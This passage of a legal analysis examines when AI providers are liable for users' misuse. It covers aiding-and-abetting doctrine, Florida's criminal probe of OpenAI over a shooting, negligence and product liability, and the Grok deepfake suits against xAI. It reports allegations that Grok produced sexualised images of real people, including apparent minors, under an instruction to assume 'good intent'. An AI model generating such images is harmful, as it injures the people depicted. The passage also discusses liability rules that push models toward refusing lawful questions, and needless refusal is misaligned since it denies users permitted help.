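In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit let the suit go ahead over a dissent. Reports about trafficking on Backpage had been public for years, so Salesforce plausibly should have known what kind of business it was serving. The plaintiffs also alleged that Salesforce went beyond supplying a standard product by repeatedly consulting Backpage about what it needed to grow, tailoring its support to those needs, and renewing the relationship several times. The court held that this could amount to taking part in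 the venture. G.G. did not have to show that Salesforce knew about her, or that it earned anything from her trafficking in particular. The *Giganews* rule in copyright is stricter about financial benefit.

The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the judges had to assume the allegations were true. Other courts have defined participation more narrowly. In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, dismissed claims against hotel franchisors that had collected royalties from hotels where trafficking took place. It held that taking a share of the revenue did not make the franchisors participants in the trafficking.

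An AI provider that simply issues a key to anyone with a credit card is a long way from Salesforce. It doesn't know its customer's business plan and gives that customer no individual help. It would come much closer if it did most of the following for a website like Backpage:

- assigned the site an account manager who discussed how to attract more advertisers
- fine-tuned a model on the site's own advertisements
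- helped write the standing instructions for the model
- renewed the contract after newspapers had reported arrests connected with the site

Providers already offer tailored support to large business customers, nearly all of them lawful. The main concern is therefore the hosted app, where the deployer is in Backpage's position. A provider that sells tailored support should probably follow news about the customers who receive it. An open-weight developer has no continuing business with the people who download its model, so it would rarely qualify, but a consultancy it runs to adapt the model for paying clients could.

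The statute has a narrow purpose, and people who lose money to a scam call can't sue under it. But some scam centres in South-East Asia force trafficked people to make the calls. Those callers might be able to sue a company that knowingly profited from the centre's business, if American law applies to events abroad.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Criminal accomplice liability is harder to establish because, under federal law, the defendant must act to further the crime and intend that it succeed. Just Security illustrates this with two prosecutions of companies whose customers were breaking the law.

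Backpage's managers not only left illegal advertisements online but also had staff edit them to remove explicit offers of sex for money, coach advertisers on getting past moderation, and limit the number of reports sent to a child protection body. Two officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. The charge was facilitating prostitution rather than aiding and abetting, but prosecutors had to prove a similar intent.

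FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, officials had warned it several times, and it kept shipping even after learning that some of the pharmacies' operators had been arrested. But it treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and they were a small part of its business. Prosecutors dropped the case without explanation four days into the 2016 trial, after the judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had never told FedEx to stop shipping for online pharmacies. The dismissal set no precedent, and UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

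Just Security concludes that warnings alone are unlikely to make an AI provider a criminal accomplice. Prosecutors would look for something closer to Backpage's conduct, such as setting up a model to bypass its own safety filters for a customer, or advising users on how to get illegal material out of it. The Department of Justice has taken a similar position on software. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that the same applies to contributing code to an open-source project. He was speaking about cryptocurrency but said the law is the same for every technology. This will reassure open-weight developers, but a policy speech doesn't bind later prosecutors or the states.

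### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing how far criminal law can reach AI providers. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

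Uthmeier relies on a Florida rule that anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. He also conceded that investigating a language model would take his office into "uncharted territory". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the FSU shooting a tragedy, denied responsibility, and said it had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

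Under Florida's standard jury instructions, someone who answers a stranger's questions about guns is not an accomplice to murder unless they intend the murder to happen. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI itself had that intent. Under a 1909 Supreme Court ruling about a railroad, an American company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, if they broke the law while doing their jobs and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. A Just Security article suggests that courts may one day apply the same test to an AI agent. That would be a big step, because a court would first have to decide that a program can have criminal intent.

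The subpoena suggests that Florida is also looking for a person who knew something. It demands OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence and on reporting crimes to the police, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and organisational charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. If no employee saw the conversations before the shooting, it is hard to see who could have intended to help the shooter.

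Prosecutors could instead charge a company with its own recklessness, which would be direct rather than secondary liability and would not require intent to help a user. Indiana charged Ford this way after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted Ford.

The investigation was still open in September 2026, and no charges had been reported by early December. Florida has also filed a civil suit against OpenAI, and on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that Uthmeier also wants the legislature to create criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in a crime. The proposal suggests that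 the existing accomplice rule may not be enough.

### When the provider has had a warning

OpenAI argues in a private suit over the Florida shooting that it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It faces a harder factual dispute over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Families of the victims allege that OpenAI failed to tell the police even though the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that another thirty complaints followed in September.

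An automated flag on a conversation does not necessarily give the provider knowledge of misuse. If no employee reads the conversation, the company has information in its files, but nobody there has formed a belief about the customer. Most flags are also wrong when lawful requests vastly outnumber misuse. The situation is quite different if an employee reviews the conversation and concludes that the customer is planning an attack.

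A reliable warning makes a large difference in the fraud case. Suppose the caller generates 200 scripts and recordings in March, and nobody complains. On 1 April a bank sends the provider six recordings in which a synthetic voice claims to be the bank's security officer, along with statements from two customers who lost money. An employee matches the recordings to one account in the provider's logs. In one version, the provider then does nothing, and the caller generates another 150 recordings in April. In another, the support team also helps the caller by correcting how the voice pronounces the bank's name.

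| Claim | March, before the warning | April, account left open | April, staff help the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aiding and abetting, if the court follows *Twitter* | Fails | Doubtful | Probably succeeds |
| Aiding and abetting, if the court follows *Casey* | Fails | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| The bank's trademark claim under *Inwood* | Fails | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
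| Criminal aiding and abetting | Fails | Unlikely to succeed | Possible |

In March the provider, like the gun makers, knows that some of its customers are criminals but not which ones. If it closes the account on 1 April, it should escape liability under every rule in the table, even if the caller opens a new account under another name the next day.

The entry marked "doubtful" is the difficult one. The provider would point out that it gave the caller the same service as everybody else, and that under *Twitter* a communication company has no general duty to cut off a customer it discovers breaking the law. It would call leaving the account open passive nonfeasance. The victim would answer that the provider did more than leave the account open, because its computers made 150 new recordings for a customer it knew to be a fraudster.

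The victim's answer isn't conclusive, because Twitter's computers also kept displaying ISIS posts and the Court still treated that as inaction. A better argument is that the help is much more closely connected to the harm here. The family in *Twitter* could not link any post to the Reina attack, whereas this victim can play the recording in court. A court that takes the balance between help and knowledge seriously should probably let this claim go to trial, but a cautious judge could easily dismiss it by relying on the language in *Twitter* about cutting off customers.

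The quality of the warning matters too. An email saying only that scammers like the company's voices gives it no new information. An accusation without recordings might come from a competitor, so a provider can reasonably take some time to check it. A company that sent all fraud reports to an unread mailbox would be taking a risk, because courts often treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it.

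The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule covers some scam calls. It prohibits giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. The person assisting doesn't have to want the fraud to succeed. Because the rule concerns calls that sell something, it would fit a call promoting a fake investment better than one in which a fake security officer asks for a password.

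If the caller had run downloaded open-weight models on a home computer, the bank could still send its recordings to the developer. The developer would then know about the fraud, but it would have no log to match the recordings to and no account to close, and it would not be generating the next recording.

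## The provider's own fault: negligence and product liability

The open-weight developer can't stop the caller, but a victim can sue over choices the developer made before publishing the model. In American law, a negligence claim accuses the developer of making the crime easier to commit through its own carelessness. Product liability, a related body of rules, covers injuries from defective goods.

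A provider that didn't know about the misuse can still be liable for negligence, though not for aiding and abetting, because the jury may decide that a reasonably careful company in its position would have looked for it. The victim must show that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

### Who owes a duty, and for what harm

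Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, and that can include guarding against other people's crimes. In 2008, Florida's highest court held that someone who stores anthrax has a duty to stop a thief from taking it and killing people with it. But judges make exceptions so that ordinary trade doesn't lead to lawsuits. A car dealer has no duty to check that a customer has a driving licence, although some unlicensed customers will crash. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses both examples in defending negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models.

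Judges will probably base a provider's duty on what its model can do. A provider might therefore owe a duty for a model's ability to design a new pathogen, which is closer to the anthrax, but not for the same model's ability to write emails, which is closer to the car.

Negligence liability also depends on the type of harm. It readily covers bodily injury and property damage, but covers purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accountants' careless audit of a company, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care.

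This weakens the claim of the victim in the fraud case, who lost savings but was not physically hurt. If a hacker shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, the patient's relatives would have a much stronger claim, even if the provider had been less careless than in the fraud case.

### When a criminal's act breaks the chain

A provider will usually argue that the criminal's act caused the harm. Lawyers call such an act an intervening cause, and it sometimes ends the provider's responsibility. Suppose a hotel never repairs a broken lock on a guest's door. If an intruder walks in and attacks the guest, the hotel can't escape responsibility by blaming the intruder, because the risk of intruders was the reason to repair the lock. But if the guest invited the attacker in, the broken lock didn't contribute to the attack.

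Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, under which a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was negligent. Otherwise, a duty to guard against crime would be worthless, since the crime would always excuse the failure to prevent it.

So the crime has to match the provider's carelessness. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model gives working instructions for disabling hospital computers, and the company releases it anyway. If a user follows those instructions and a patient dies, the death results from the company's carelessness. If the user instead has the model translate a threatening letter, the test result is unrelated to the crime.

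It is harder to say how specifically the provider must foresee the crime. Tyler Tone of FIRE, a free speech group, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026) that the publisher of a guide to blowing up one named building has much more reason to expect that bombing than the developer of a general model, even if the model would produce the same text. Tone accepts that repeated warnings could change this. Before the bank's warning in the fraud case, a claimant would have to show that the provider's safeguards were too weak for customers in general, but afterwards the claimant could point to one account that a careful company would have closed.

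A provider that left the account open could argue, as Twitter did successfully, that it merely failed to act. This defence is weaker in negligence. Under California's standard jury instruction, a person can be negligent by failing to act. The provider would also be running the service that created the risk.

The claimant must also show that the careless part of the provider's conduct contributed to the harm. If a company skipped a safety test, this means showing that the test would have found the problem and led the company to fix it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it. In cases about missing warnings, for example, they may presume that the injured person would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998),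 a federal appeals court let the factfinder infer causation when a careless act had raised the risk of a type of accident and an accident of that type then happened.

These relaxations don't help a victim who can't say which model the criminal used. An API provider's logs may show this, but a hacker running downloaded weights at home leaves no such record. Developers therefore have another reason to give up control, besides weakening the supervision claim against them. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can treat the choice of a riskier form of release as careless in itself.

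### The coding tutor

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Many scholars prefer this rule for AI because victims wouldn't have to work out what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan objects that it gives bad results when the harm comes from misuse. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's crypto wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though all the model did was teach programming well.

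The deeper objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for the harm its product causes even though other people receive most of the benefit. Suppose the tutoring feature is worth $10 million a year to society, but the developer collects only $1 million of that because most of the gain goes to users, their employers and their employers' customers. Criminals who learned from the feature cause $3 million of harm a year, which no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $7 million better off with the feature. Under strict liability the developer loses $2 million and switches it off. Under negligence the developer keeps it, because offering it isn't careless and so the developer isn't liable for the harm.

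Weil's answer is to subsidise AI that benefits outsiders, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model refuses to do. A subsidised developer that must pay whenever somebody misuses information about safe doses of a medicine still has good reason to make its model refuse questions about them. Only a subsidy for answering those particular questions would help, and no legislature is likely to create thousands of such subsidies. This seems right, especially for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

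Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse. But he leaves open how far their liability should extend, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. The flexibility he values in negligence therefore means that a developer can't know in advance which release a jury will consider careless, and that a victim's case may never reach a jury.

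### Dynamite, tigers and bankruptcy

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that the law treat frontier AI development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as it already treats using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Someone who sets off dynamite must pay a neighbour hit by the rubble, and a tiger's owner must pay if it bites someone, even if both took reasonable precautions. Weil argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

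An activity is abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly isn't in common use, because it requires enormous computing power, and expects the dispute to be about the risk. Ramakrishnan expects frontier AI to be in common use soon, as more companies develop dangerous models. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the rule for such activities to sellers, since the danger when people misuse guns, for instance, comes from the shooting rather than the sale.

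The rule would also require courts to distinguish dangerous abilities from ordinary ones. The ability to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid is clearly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could only draw the line by weighing risks against benefits, as it would in a negligence case anyway.

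Weil's best argument concerns a company that took every available precaution and released a dangerous model anyway. Juries in negligence cases usually consider whether the defendant should have been more careful, and in Weil's view they have nothing to fault if the company could not have been. Ramakrishnan disputes this. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anybody to take, so releasing a model can be careless in the same way. He is probably right about the doctrine, but Weil's worry may still hold in practice, because a judge might hesitate to let jurors decide that a product millions of people use should never have been released.

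The two also differ over disasters too large for a company to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose between three safety programmes. The last column below adds the cost of each programme to the damages the company should expect to pay under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damages, limited to the company's $5 billion | Total for the company |
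|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The basic programme is the cheapest for the company because the company can't lose more than it owns. Counting the full $200 billion, the comprehensive programme would be by far the cheapest for society. Under negligence, if a jury would clear a company that had adopted the advanced programme, that programme would cost the company only $50 million, less than the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the incentive exists only for the advanced one. If only the comprehensive programme would satisfy a jury, the company would do better to risk bankruptcy with the basic one.

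Weil's proposal on punitive damages would address this gap by letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters while the company still has money (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Suppose every programme carries a 20% chance of a $10 million accident that reveals the danger without causing the disaster. To make up for the damages nobody could collect after a disaster, a court would have to award about $975 million against a company with the comprehensive programme and $9.75 billion against one with the basic programme. The second award would bankrupt the company, and avoiding it would be worth far more than the extra $190 million for better safety.

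The weakness is that a court would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the odds would produce a tenfold error in the award. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Here even the smaller award is nearly a hundred times the compensation.

### Product liability and published weights

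Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence. In California, if somebody shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in their injury, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. This resembles the comparison that Menell and Nimmer wanted courts to make in copyright cases.

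American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida decided that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The parties later settled. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims against them continue.

Even if models are products, product liability rules apply only to people who sell or commercially distribute them. Ramakrishnan thinks this arguably includes a company that gives away its weights to boost another part of its business. It almost certainly doesn't include a developer with no commercial motive, or one whose weights are stolen. Courts could extend the rules further, but product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built the free model into an app might then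 be liable for the model's defects too.

A provider can also be careless even when its model and monitoring software are well designed. For example, the software may correctly flag a customer who is planning a cyberattack, but the employee who should review the flag may ignore it.

Product rules also focus on the buyer, whereas the victims of misuse are usually other people. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over fertiliser that somebody had turned into a bomb, because the injured claimant couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A model that makes a convincing fake voice for a criminal works as a customer would expect, and the person who hears the voice had no expectations of the model.

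Some scholars would instead treat the model as the developer's employee and make the developer vicariously liable when the model does something that would be a wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan finds several problems with this. One is that a model no longer works for its developer once a stranger downloads it, just as a young person doesn't work for the charity that once trained them. Another is that a model can behave reasonably while its developer does not. Suppose a user obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to be researching defences against it. A sensible person might have believed the story, but a developer that monitored its service properly would have noticed the user's other requests.

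The employee rule would also give developers a poor incentive. A company might limit a dangerous ability by training its model to refuse suspicious users, or by checking every user's identity before granting access. If the company were liable only for the model's own misjudgements, it would have a reason to choose refusals even if identity checks worked better.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that the liability rule should depend on the application and the type of harm, and that treating all AI as a product, all as a service or all as immune will usually be unworkable. Their approach suits misuse well, because a single incident can involve several kinds of fault. A feature that undresses people in photographs looks like a design problem, while neglecting a complaint looks like ordinary negligence. But the approach would also mean more argument at the start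 of every case about which rule applies. Abraham and Sharkey regard it as an open question whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like the same subject.

### Does giving the model away excuse the developer?

Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), criticises the assumption that people who release models freely are immune from liability. He traces it to charitable immunity, an old and now discredited legal rule that protected charities from claims by people they had injured. Choi argues that the public benefits of free software or free AI don't remove the reasons for requiring due care, just as a free clinic must still sterilise its needles.

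The fine-tune case is a good test of this argument. Suppose the stranger trains a free image model to make sexual pictures of real people, and that either of two developers might have published the model. The first trained its model on a huge collection of web images, including pornography, and relied on a filter that any user can delete. The second removed sexual images from the training data and checked whether a little fine-tuning would restore the ability to make them. If Choi is right and a court accepts a duty for this kind of harm, both developers owed the people in the pictures due care. A jury could easily find the first developer careless but would have trouble finding the same of the second.

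The jury still considers public benefits when deciding what was reasonable. Outside researchers often need a model's weights to study how it works, so a jury may find some risk in an open release reasonable. Under Choi's argument, the developer therefore loses immunity, but publishing the weights isn't careless in itself.

The first developer could still argue, with some force, that the stranger's changes were the decisive cause of the harm. Zhang (2026) partly supports this in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, arguing that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and that responsibility should follow control. But if people have often altered similar models for this purpose, the risk of alteration is what made the release careless, so the alteration shouldn't break the chain of causation. Ramakrishnan is much less sure that the law should help a victim if the developer had installed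 safeguards and somebody else removed them, because such claims could make open development unaffordable.

The developer's other argument is that the stranger could have used another free model with the same result. This argument would be quite strong in 2026, when many such models exist. It works less well for a developer whose model was clearly better at the task, or who published before anyone else.

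### St. Clair v. xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in January 2026. She alleges that people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual pictures of her and post them on X, Musk's social network. According to Newsday, one person altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. She told Fortune (2026) that X users were using pictures from her own profile.

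St. Clair is suing only xAI, not the people who typed the prompts. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists her claims. Several are standard in product cases: defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive business practices, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. The other two are intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of statutory privacy rights. None is a claim that xAI aided and abetted its users. A pending Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create similar product claims under federal law.

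The two unusual claims probably matter a great deal, because humiliation is the main harm here and negligence law rarely compensates it. Of the product claims, defective design fits best, because a manufacturing defect usually means that one item was made incorrectly, and Grok behaved the same way for everyone.

A proposed class action by minors shows what evidence of bad design looks like. According to the law firm that filed it, Lieff Cabraser (2026), xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" and instructed Grok to assume "good intent" when users mentioned a "teenage" subject or a "girl". The firm also cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. If the allegations are true, xAI would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, and it chose the feature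 and the instruction itself, even if users wrote the prompts.

xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, KQED reports. The plaintiffs will want to use this to show that a safer design was possible all along. Federal evidence rules generally don't let a plaintiff prove fault by pointing to a later repair, but they do allow the evidence if the defendant claims that the repair wasn't feasible.

So far the parties have mostly fought about where to hold the cases. St. Clair filed in a New York state court, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to her lawyers' announcement, C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service by suing in New York. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying". In July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of St. Clair's case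 to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

xAI did worse in California. There a federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action over Grok's sexual images or send it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. No court appears to have decided whether Grok's image feature was defective or whether xAI was careless.

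In misuse suits, unlike in ordinary consumer cases, the person harmed may never have accepted the company's terms of service. St. Clair had an X account, but many people in such pictures have never used the service. KQED reports that one claimant in the California case, who isn't alleged to use X, learned of the images after her father was arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material. A company can't easily hold someone like her to its terms.

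AI companies can also raise the First Amendment as a defence, since it protects speech from government restriction, including damages awards. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after trusting an encyclopaedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone argues that most chatbot answers deserve the same protection from both product liability and negligence claims.

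This defence looks much weaker for Grok's pictures. The mushroom hunters were readers who acted on bad information, but the person in a sexual deepfake hasn't relied on anything. Tone's protected area covers output that the law would protect if it were printed in a book or said by a stranger, and a sexual image of a real child would not qualify. Pictures of adults are a harder case, and privacy law may suit them better than product law.

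### What victims gain and what they have to prove

Negligence and product liability claims cover conduct that secondary liability does not, mainly decisions the provider made before anyone misused the model. They help more in some test cases than in others, as the table shows.

| Test case | What a claim over the provider's own fault adds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Very little, since the studio can already sue over the copying without proving carelessness | Federal copyright law displaces most state claims about copying |
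| Fraud | A claim that doesn't depend on what the provider knew about the caller | The victim lost money and suffered no physical injury |
| Fine-tune, with sexual images of real people | A claim against a developer that had no control after release | Emotional harm, the stranger's changes and the availability of other models |
| Hosted app | Claims against the provider and the deployer for weak safeguards, even if neither could identify the user | Showing which company should have caught the misuse |

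The victim does not have to prove knowledge or intent, but does have to prove what a careful company would have done and that doing so would have prevented the harm. Much of the evidence will come from the company's own files. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and pointed to its published results.

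Test records can therefore help either side, but Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from creating them. A company that investigates a danger may give future claimants evidence that its model can cause that kind of harm. The records may also show that the company knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Other industries have the same problem, but the public depends unusually heavily on AI companies to discover what their models can do. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, because claimants would still need evidence of causation and look for proof of recklessness to win larger damages.

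Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could make a company pay extra damages if it harmed somebody and had not taken reasonable steps to investigate, or had not hired independent investigators, but he doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, was the best way to regulate AI. He now wants independent inspectors to have the legal power to check companies' safety work before anyone is hurt, because AI systems have begun to show highly dangerous abilities.

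## Safe harbours and immunities built for platforms

Congress has mostly limited what victims can claim from websites and gun makers. Section 512 of the copyright statute limits the copyright liability of online services that meet a list of conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, with almost no conditions. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) protects gun companies when someone commits a crime with a gun. Congress passed all three between 1996 and 2005, long before companies sold access to generative models. The more recent Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the consent of the people shown.

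### What Section 512 asks of a service

Section 512 dates from 1998 and covers four activities: carrying other people's data, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, storing material for users, and linking to material elsewhere. A company that meets the conditions for one of these pays no damages for infringement arising from that activity, but a court can still order the company to block an item or close an account.

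Every protected company must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", tell users about it and reasonably apply it. In an earlier suit by the music company BMG, the Fourth Circuit held in 2018 that Cox had lost its protection because it had not seriously applied its policy.

Companies that store material for users must also follow a procedure called notice and takedown, which the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out:

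1. The company registers an agent to receive complaints.
2. A copyright owner sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work, the infringing material and where to find it.
3. The company promptly removes the material and tells the user.
4. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake.
5. The company restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has sued the user.

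Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damage. A company must remove material even without a notice if it knows that the material infringes, or knows facts that make the infringement obvious, but it doesn't have to search for infringement.

### Control that takes "something more"

A company that stores users' material also loses its protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control". The test for vicarious liability uses almost the same wording. Read literally, this condition would deny protection to nearly any website that earns money from pirated material, because websites can delete what users post.

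Viacom, the Premier League and other copyright owners sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. The trial judge held that YouTube could not control an infringement, within the meaning of section 512, unless it knew about the particular clip. In the Second Circuit's *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), Judge José Cabranes rejected that reading because it would make the control clause redundant. A company that knows about an infringing clip and leaves it up already loses its protection under another condition. He also refused to treat the clause as a restatement of vicarious liability. The power to remove material would then count as control, so a company would disqualify itself by removing infringing clips as section 512 requires.

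Cabranes concluded that control requires "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. Cybernet, for example, met this test by giving the websites in its network detailed instructions on layout and content and refusing access to those that disobeyed. A company that induced infringement might also meet it. Both kinds of company would substantially influence what users did.

In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025), the Second Circuit held that staff at Vimeo, a video site, did not exercise control by promoting favourite videos and banning some types, such as recordings of people playing video games. Users posted about 43,000 videos a day in 2012, when Vimeo had 74 employees. Judge Pierre Leval explained the clause by reasoning that checking every upload for infringement would ruin most websites, but that a company already spending heavily on shaping its users' posts could check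 them at little extra expense.

That reasoning works against image generators, which shape every picture they deliver. Many providers also scan prompts and outputs. They could argue that scanning for weapons or child abuse is unrelated to copyright, a point Leval left open, but the pictures would still be generated by their own models.

### Is a generated picture stored at a user's direction?

The storage protection covers only infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", so an AI provider may fail to qualify before a court considers the control clause. The court in *Viacom* held that this wording covered YouTube's converting videos to a standard format, playing them and suggesting related ones, because these functions gave people access to what users had stored.

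Anderson (2026), in *Reasonable Intelligence*, thinks that chatbot outputs could qualify too, because the service saves them in a chat history for the user to retrieve and courts have been generous about which services they accept. A court would probably still put the making of a picture outside the safe harbour, because the copy exists before anybody stores it, though no court appears to have decided the point for a generative model. The studio's complaint is that the provider's computers made the picture, and deleting the chat history would not resolve that. YouTube converted a film that a user had uploaded, whereas an image generator can draw Darth Vader for a user who uploaded nothing.

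The other three protections don't fit much better. The protection for carrying data requires the company to pass on the user's material unchanged. The one for links could help a chatbot that searches the web and links to a pirated article, but not one that repeats the article's text. The EU's Digital Services Act raises a similar difficulty because it protects hosts only for information "provided by a recipient of the service".

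The storage protection does fit some things that AI companies do besides running a model, such as storing pictures that customers upload or running a public gallery. A company might be protected for displaying a gallery picture and still face a claim for generating it. To qualify, it would also need a workable policy on repeat infringers. Anderson points out that people can use ChatGPT and Gemini without registering, which leaves the provider no account to close. In the hosted-app case, the provider can close only the deployer's account.

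### What a takedown notice can reach

Notice and takedown relies on the copyright owner to find the infringing item and say where it is. A studio that finds its character in an online shop can complain to the shop's host. The AI provider's copy is in a private account with no public address, so Anderson expects the procedure to do little for copyright owners while giving AI companies undeserved protection from liability.

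| What the notice complains about | What the recipient could remove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A picture in an online shop | The picture | The notice goes to the shop's host, not the AI provider |
| A picture in a customer's chat history | The saved copy | The studio can't see it, and the customer probably has another |
| Any future picture of the character | Nothing yet | A notice has to identify existing material |
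| A stranger's altered model on a hosting site | The file and its page | Existing downloads still work |
| A developer's weights on its own site | The file | The developer isn't storing them for a user |

The studio can still ask the provider to filter future pictures, but the request doesn't trigger Section 512's duty to remove material.

The altered model is a harder case. If a court agreed with the Munich judges that weights can contain a copy, the studio could argue that the file is infringing. If it didn't, the studio could still rely on the statute, which also covers material that is "the subject of infringing activity". The host might well remove the file without waiting for a court to decide.

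In the fine-tune case, Section 512 is most useful for finding the stranger. A copyright owner who has sent a proper notice can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires the hosting site to identify the stranger, as far as it can. To restore the file through a counter-notice, the stranger would have to give a name and address and agree to be sued in an American court, which somebody who chose a pseudonym is unlikely to do.

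### What the safe harbour is worth after *Cox*

Since *Cox*, a company that only knows about infringement no longer needs Section 512 to defeat a contributory claim. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* still advises companies to comply with Section 512. The safe harbour also covers direct infringement, which *Cox* did not address, and it can end a lawsuit early and cheaply. Copyright owners may also argue that a company encouraged infringement.

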